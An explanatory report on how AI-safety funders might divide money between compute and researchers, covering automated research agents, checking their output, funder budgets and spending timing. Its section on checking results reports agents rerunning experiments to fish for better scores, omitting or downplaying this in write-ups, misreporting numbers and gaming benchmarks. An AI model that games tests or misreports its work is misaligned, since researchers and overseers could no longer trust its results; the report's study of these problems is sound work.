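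In both of these runs, the agents spent less than half of the $3,000, although they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it. This suggests that something other than compute was the constraint. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol did use up its $3,000, in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper. More money might have helped that run, but most of the money had gone on trying one hypothesis after another, and the paper had many of the same faults.

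Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample but used older models. Three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, and none was good enough for a leading conference. Giving the agents more powerful GPUs didn't fix this.

These results may not hold for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. But the newest models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

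### Who checks the results?

Agents can already produce research much faster than people can check it. Zhang and colleagues spent about $1,000 on all 117 papers, or $9 each. If a senior researcher paid $150 an hour took eight hours to check each paper, checking them all would cost $140,000 and take nearly half a year. Eight hours may be too little, since Kirgis and colleagues say a thorough review takes an expert days.

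Agents' work needs careful checking because their reports can be misleading. Both agents in Epoch AI's test reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye say that researchers had to check every result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reported numbers didn't match the agent's own data in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

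Other AI systems can do some of the checking. Chen and colleagues used one to inspect each method's code before it ran and another to look for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded it from their results. Automated reviewers are less reliable at judging whether research is good. Zhang and colleagues tested one that read only the finished papers, and it would have accepted 52% of a sample that a leading conference had rejected. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

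The answers to some safety questions are hard even for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, on which experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, on which they may not. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they rely on indirect evidence and have to judge how much it shows.

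Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors on these tasks to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Agents built on the same model may also share mistakes. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%, and paying for 100 more studies by the same agents wouldn't reduce it. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote the paper, so Resolution is presumably aware of this risk.

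The table shows how much of the checking a computer can do for different tasks.

| Task | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known flaw | Scores on hidden benchmarks and tests of general ability | Whether the benchmarks measure the behaviour that matters |
| Proving a theorem | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether its definitions and assumptions fit real AI systems |
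| Writing and running an experiment | Whether the code works and the reported numbers match the data | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Choosing what to study | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Individual test results | How far to trust the tests, and how to combine them |

For the tasks in the last two rows, senior researchers' time is likely to become the main limit as agents get cheaper. Outside organisations are already short of mentors, who are largely the same people. More compute would worsen the shortage by producing more results for them to check.

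For the first row, people can do most of the checking in advance by building a good benchmark. That takes skilled work, but agents can then test thousands of methods against it with little extra human time. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing these benchmarks. They also found that people have to keep repairing the benchmarks. Some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and others found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the benchmarks to block them, the agents found new tricks.

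## How should philanthropies divide money between compute and people?

A funder whose grantees spend very little on compute should probably move some money towards it, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The case for a very large shift is weaker, and the funder should release the money in stages as results come in. A team can rent GPUs in an afternoon but may need years to train a good researcher, so a funder that expects to buy a lot of AI labour later has reason to pay for people first.

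### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects its 2026 total to pass $1 billion and is urging strong grantees to budget more for both compute and salaries.

A funder bulletin from August 2026 gives totals for the rest of the field. Many are estimates, and planned grants can fall through.

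| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60M | $350M | 13 | Estimate: twice the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2 | Estimate: $130M granted by summer |
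| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 8 | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 | Middle of its planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors | $0 | $20M | 2 | No basis given |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own $351 million because it is the sum of public grants from two funds, which presumably pay for policy work as well. The 2026 column comes to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, but it includes some money twice because these funders also give to one another.

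None of these totals separates compute from other spending. Spending 5% of the $1.8 billion on compute would pay for about 3,500 rented H100s for a year at the November market price of $2.95 an hour, and spending 30% would pay for about 21,000.

The number of staff a funder has may affect the split more than any theory about research does. The OpenAI Foundation would have to commit $125 million for each person it has working on AI safety, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving. A funder with so few staff for its money could end up buying a lot of compute whether or not its grantees were short of it, because increasing the compute budget of a group it already knows takes little staff time.

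Passing money to another organisation to distribute doesn't necessarily solve this. FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate anyone else.

### What each answer would mean for grants

If compute is what most limits safety research, the simplest remedy is for funders to add more money for compute to their existing grants. A fund for small, fast grants would help academics who have a few GPUs but no money to query hosted models. Several funders could also reserve chips together for their grantees, which would help teams too small to get a good contract alone, or, most ambitiously, set up a shared cluster.

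If a shortage of people is the main limit, the money should go to mentors, research managers, training programmes, grantmakers and better pay. A post from the blog The Counterfactual proposes recruiting senior researchers from the labs' capabilities teams, and says most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. At $750,000, one such hire would cost as much as renting 29 H100s for a year, or giving 15 researchers $50,000 each for compute. The hire could still be the better use of the money if those 15 researchers have enough chips but nobody to supervise them.

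Money isn't always enough to get people, because good candidates have other offers and won't wait. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab and started a new organisation with seed funding from Coefficient Giving. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had moved more slowly. Coefficient Giving has since approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. (80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, and its profile is meant to recruit grantmakers.)

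If teams are short of both people and compute, a funder that adds only one will soon leave them limited by the other. A joint budget avoids this by letting hiring and compute grow together, as Coefficient Giving did when it made part of Resolution's grant depend on both.

Funders set most of the split between compute and people when they choose whom to fund, even if their grants are unrestricted. For example, a funder that backs five theory groups instead of a team training large models has chosen to spend almost nothing on GPUs. Unrestricted grants are still a good default, because grantees usually know better than funders what they lack.

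### A $10 million portfolio

Suppose a funder's grantees spend $9.5 million a year on people and $0.5 million on compute. Moving $1 million from people to compute would triple spending on compute and cut spending on people by about a tenth.

In the formula for partial substitution introduced earlier, the best share to spend on compute is a. If a is 0.3, output changes by a factor of

(1.5 ÷ 0.5)^0.3 × (8.5 ÷ 9.5)^0.7 ≈ 1.29

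so it rises by about 29%. If a is 0.05, the portfolio already had the best split, and the factor is

(1.5 ÷ 0.5)^0.05 × (8.5 ÷ 9.5)^0.95 ≈ 0.95

so output falls by about 5%. A funder that can't tell which value is right can work out how confident it would have to be in the higher one for the move to raise output on average.

| Moved to compute | New compute share | Output if a = 0.3 | Output if a = 0.05 | Confidence in 0.3 needed |
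|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 10% | +19% | −2% | 8% |
| $1 million | 15% | +29% | −5% | 15% |
| $2.5 million | 30% | +38% | −18% | 32% |

The first million is therefore a good bet even for a funder that mostly believes the people claim, but the next $1.5 million is not. It adds less than 10 percentage points if a is 0.3 and subtracts 13 if a is 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the funder is at least about 58% confident in the higher value.

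A growing budget makes the choice easier, since nobody has to lose a job. If the funder adds $1 million to the original portfolio and spends it all on compute, output rises by 39% when a is 0.3 and by 6% when a is 0.05. Spending it on people instead raises output by 7% when a is 0.3 and by 10% when a is 0.05. Wrongly choosing compute therefore gives up about 4 percentage points of extra output, compared with about 32 for wrongly choosing people.

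The result depends heavily on the share of a portfolio that already goes to compute. At 20%, there is much less to gain, and several well-funded groups may already be at that level.

The split matters more if projects need researchers and compute in fixed proportions. In the earlier invented project, each researcher-year at $200,000 needs $50,000 of compute. The portfolio could pay 47 researchers but run only 10 projects, and moving $1 million from salaries to compute would allow 30. If each project needed only $10,000 of compute, which is more than Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning study would cost even with many failed experiments, the portfolio would already have enough compute, and moving the money would cut output by about 11%. Real teams would run smaller experiments rather than leave 37 researchers idle for a year, so the extra compute would less than triple their output.

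Both versions also treat the portfolio as one team. In practice, one grantee may need ten times its current compute and another may need no more than it has, so tripling every grantee's compute budget would waste much of the money. The calculation supports finding the grantees who are furthest below their best share. A funder could start by asking each grantee what it would give up to get another $50,000 of GPU time.

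### Hobbhahn's staged grants

Marius Hobbhahn's proposal for $100 million grants is the most detailed plan for a joint budget for compute and people that grows as projects show results. The grants would fund projects that use AI agents to do safety work on a huge scale. A funder would promise to pay for much larger versions of anything that worked, and would release the money in steps.

| Step | Compute | Salaries and other costs | Compute share | What the team must show first |
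|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $2 million | 60% | A plausible sketch of a method that could scale, ideally with early results |
| 2 | $10 million | $4 million | 71% | Results that meet a test agreed at step 1 |
| 3 | $100 million | $8 million | 93% | Further results with little or no fall in returns, and a measure that still tracks safety |

The default test is a graph of how some measure of safety that both sides accept changes with the money spent on the method. For example, a team that searches models for hidden flaws might count the distinct, serious ones it finds. To get from step 2 to step 3, the team might have to add four more points at higher levels of spending. Hobbhahn thinks this could take as little as a few months. After step 3, the team would publish its method and perhaps help labs adopt it, or ask for $1 billion if returns still hadn't fallen.

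Funding in steps limits how much the funder can lose on a method that doesn't scale. By the time it decides on the $108 million grant, it has spent $19 million, or 15% of the total. It can also stop after the first $5 million.

Under the budget-share rule, the best share for compute stays the same as the budget grows, but the plan raises it from 60% to 93%. Spending on compute grows 33-fold, while spending on people and everything else grows fourfold. This split makes sense only if agents can do nearly all the extra work, including most of the checking. That assumption fits Hobbhahn's leading example, monitoring AI systems for bad behaviour, where one team of agents can try to sneak harmful actions past another and each attempt has a clear result. Hobbhahn is much less sure about conceptual alignment research, because current models' ideas there seem poor, and expects many grants for it to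 fail early.

The obvious objection is that once $100 million depends on a measure rising, the people and agents working on it will find ways to raise it that have little to do with safety. A count of flaws, for example, rises if the agents report trivial flaws or report the same one many times in different words. Hobbhahn accepts that this may happen, but says that if every measure ends up gamed, that is useful evidence too, and the funder should stop the programme.

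This reply works only if someone notices when the reported flaws are false, duplicated or unimportant. Suppose the method reports one flaw per $1,000 spent, so that $100 million yields 100,000 reports. If an expert paid $150 an hour needs an hour for each report, checking them all would take 50 people a full year and cost $15 million, more than the grant's whole staff budget. Checking a random 1,000 would cost $150,000 and show what share of the reports was real to within about 3 percentage points. But a sample would miss most duplicates, because two copies of the same flaw would rarely both be in it, and a sample of any size wouldn't show whether the flaws matter.

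Funders could have an outside group hold a hidden test and run it before each new grant. Chen and colleagues did something similar in their experiments on automated alignment research, where they kept one benchmark for each flaw hidden from the agents. Wen and colleagues' agents kept finding new tricks, which suggests that the outside group would have to replace the test fairly often, so the budget should include the group's staff from the start.

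Another weakness of the jump to step 3 is that a graph of spending up to $10 million doesn't show what happens at $100 million, and returns often fall just beyond the tested range. The funder could split the third grant into, say, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million. This would take a little more time but could save most of the money if returns fall.

### Cash or credits

A funder can give researchers money for compute or give them the compute itself. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants request any combination of grant money, office space and compute. It favours projects whose members will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, a condition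 that a cloud provider wouldn't impose.

A company with spare chips can give away credits at little cost. A philanthropy has to buy them, so giving credits instead of cash makes sense only if the discount outweighs the loss of flexibility. Suppose it can buy $100,000 of credits for $75,000. A researcher who would have bought $100,000 of compute anyway gets the full value of the credits, and so gains more than from $75,000 in cash. Another researcher needs only $50,000 of compute and would use the rest for extra repeat runs, which they value at half price. The credits are worth $50,000 + $25,000 = $75,000 to that researcher, the same as the cash. Anyone who needs less than $50,000 of compute, and values the rest the same way, should prefer cash.

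Credits also limit researchers to what one supplier sells. Tinker credits won't pay for 10,000 answers from a closed frontier model, and GPU credits are no use to someone who needs an engineer for three months. Credits do help when an employer's rules make it slow to buy cloud services with grant money. Funders can avoid most of these problems by offering a choice, as Foresight does, though this takes a little more administration.

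### Renting or owning

Buying a cluster looks cheaper than renting one only if the cost of running it is left out. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of a machine with eight A100s at just under $200,000, or $40,000 a year over five years. If the machine runs constantly, that is $0.57 per A100-hour. An A100 does less than half the work of an H100, so the equivalent price for an H100-hour is about $1.28, compared with $2.95 to rent one.

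A single lab would also have to pay someone to look after the machine. Assuming that this and the electricity cost $75,000 a year, the price of an H100-hour's worth of work would rise to $3.69, and renting would be cheaper even if the lab kept its machine busy all the time.

A large cluster spreads those costs over more GPUs. A cluster of 256 A100s, the size of the Center for AI Safety's, would cost $1.88 million a year, assuming $600,000 of that went to staff, power and space. At full use, that is about $1.89 for an H100-hour's worth of work. The cluster would cost less than renting if its GPUs were busy more than 64% of the time. If rents fell to $2 an hour, that threshold would rise to 94%, and at $4 it would be 47%.

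Owning chips is therefore partly a bet on future rental prices, which rose sharply in early 2026 and may now be falling. Chips also become outdated. A team that bought A100s five years ago can barely fit the larger open-weight models on them, while a team that rents can switch to newer chips next month. An owned cluster also has a fixed size, which is a poor fit for a team that needs 500 GPUs for a week and none for the rest of the month.

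For most funders, the sensible middle course is probably to reserve rented GPUs for a year and share them among grantees. They would get much of the discount and protection from shortages without running a data centre, and could stop after a year if the GPUs sat idle. They would still need staff time to decide who uses the GPUs first.

### Does buying compute fund the labs?

Some of the money that safety funders spend on compute goes to the companies whose products worry them. Researchers who query Claude or GPT pay Anthropic or OpenAI, and using agents to do research costs much more than asking a model a few thousand questions.

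At present the sums are too small to matter much to the labs. If Coefficient Giving spent 30% of its expected $1 billion on compute, and all of that bought tokens from frontier labs, the labs would receive $300 million a year. Anthropic alone spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The labs would also have to pay for the chips that run the queries, so their profit would be less than $300 million.

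The worry grows at the scale some people now imagine. A philanthropic programme buying $10 billion of AI labour would cover Anthropic's compute bill for three months at that rate. Funders could pay the labs less by running open-weight models on rented chips where such models are good enough, although some of that money would still reach chipmakers and raise demand for the hardware the labs use.

Paying for model access may also make evaluators more independent. An evaluator that relies on free credits from a lab has a reason not to annoy it. One that buys tokens at list price with a foundation's money risks losing only a supplier if it publishes an unwelcome result, provided the lab doesn't also control its access to unreleased models.

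Another objection to compute grants is that the labs already run many safety experiments, so outsiders would be paying to repeat them. This is a fair reason to doubt some grants, but it applies least to work the labs have little incentive to do or publish, such as independent tests of their models.

### Spend now or save for AI labour?

If AI labour keeps getting cheaper and better, a donor might do more good by waiting. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites earlier research on the "patient philanthropist", who invests now to give more later. The dispute over when to give has become more pressing because much larger sums may soon be available.

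The amount of new philanthropic money is uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast of about $40 billion a year from Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Only a fraction of either amount would go to AI safety.

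Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, estimates that almost $100 billion is available for AI safety, mostly from Anthropic, and says another reasonable person puts the total at about $40 billion. The field's nonprofits spend about $1 billion a year. Stein-Perlman thinks the best remaining opportunities are already several times worse than the average, and that doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar further. On these guesses, there may be 30 times as much money as safety organisations can use. One of the few things the rest could buy is AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do most AI research and improve very quickly.

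The Counterfactual post also expresses doubt that research can absorb billions, but it proposes spending most of the money on mass media and political campaigns instead of waiting for AI labour.

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought argue that a donor who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, and that most philanthropic money should be given away during the explosion, not before it. MacAskill has suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30% to 50%.

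Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, argues that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI because future donors already hold shares in AI companies.

1. Assume, with Stein-Perlman, that doubling the field's spending halves the value of an extra dollar.
2. A donor saves $1 in AI shares, which grow tenfold. The donor now has $10.
3. Other donors hold similar shares, so their wealth also grows tenfold. If they also give away three times as large a share of it as they do now, the field's spending grows 30-fold.
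4. Each dollar is then worth a thirtieth of what it was. The donor's $10 does a third as much good as $1 would have done at the start.

The tenfold return cancels out because everyone gets it. In this example, saving is better only if opportunities have become more than three times as good at any given level of spending. Cheap, capable AI labour might improve them that much. But applying Stein-Perlman's guess about one doubling to a 30-fold increase is a large extrapolation. The case for investing is stronger for a donor whose wealth is not in AI, or who expects other AI donors to ignore safety.

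A comment on Manifund's post quotes a blunter objection from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks money will matter far less by then because either people will already have lost or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to acting early. It models a regulator that makes a lab shift compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one set of simulations and from 25% to 14% in another. Early work helps because what researchers learn also lowers the risk at later stages. The percentages depend on assumed inputs, and a philanthropy can't reallocate a lab's compute, but its grantees' knowledge accumulates in the same way.

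The arguments for waiting to spend apply mainly to compute, though most of this debate doesn't separate compute from people. The price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling, so a team that buys tokens next year will get more for its money. Waiting makes less sense for spending on people. Coefficient Giving holds that a dollar now is worth more to an organisation than a dollar in two years, since hiring and planning take time. Researchers also need to gain experience before an intelligence explosion starts if they are to direct AI labour during it and judge the results. A donor could therefore fund mentors and training now and keep some of its compute budget for later. It shouldn't keep all of it, because teams also need practice at running large numbers of agents, and Hobbhahn's first step would cost only $5 million.

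The money may also never arrive. Much of it is in shares, and Stein-Perlman expects that Anthropic's staff and investors won't be able to sell freely until about six months after the company's November 2026 listing. Several of the main safety funders have a lot of money in AI, so a crash would hit them at the same time as the labs. In October 2026, Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked how likely the leading labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss to funders might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.

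The risk of a crash is a reason to spend the least certain money on rented compute. Suppose the $10 million portfolio loses 40% of its income, or $4 million. If it spends 5% on compute, cancelling all its rentals saves only $0.5 million, and it has to cut 17 or 18 researchers at $200,000 each to save the rest. If it spends 30% on compute, it can cancel $3 million of rentals and lose only five people. The remaining researchers would be limited to small experiments for a while, but GPUs would probably be cheap after a crash, and renting them again is far easier than rebuilding a team. A funder that had bought its own cluster would have much less spending it could cancel.
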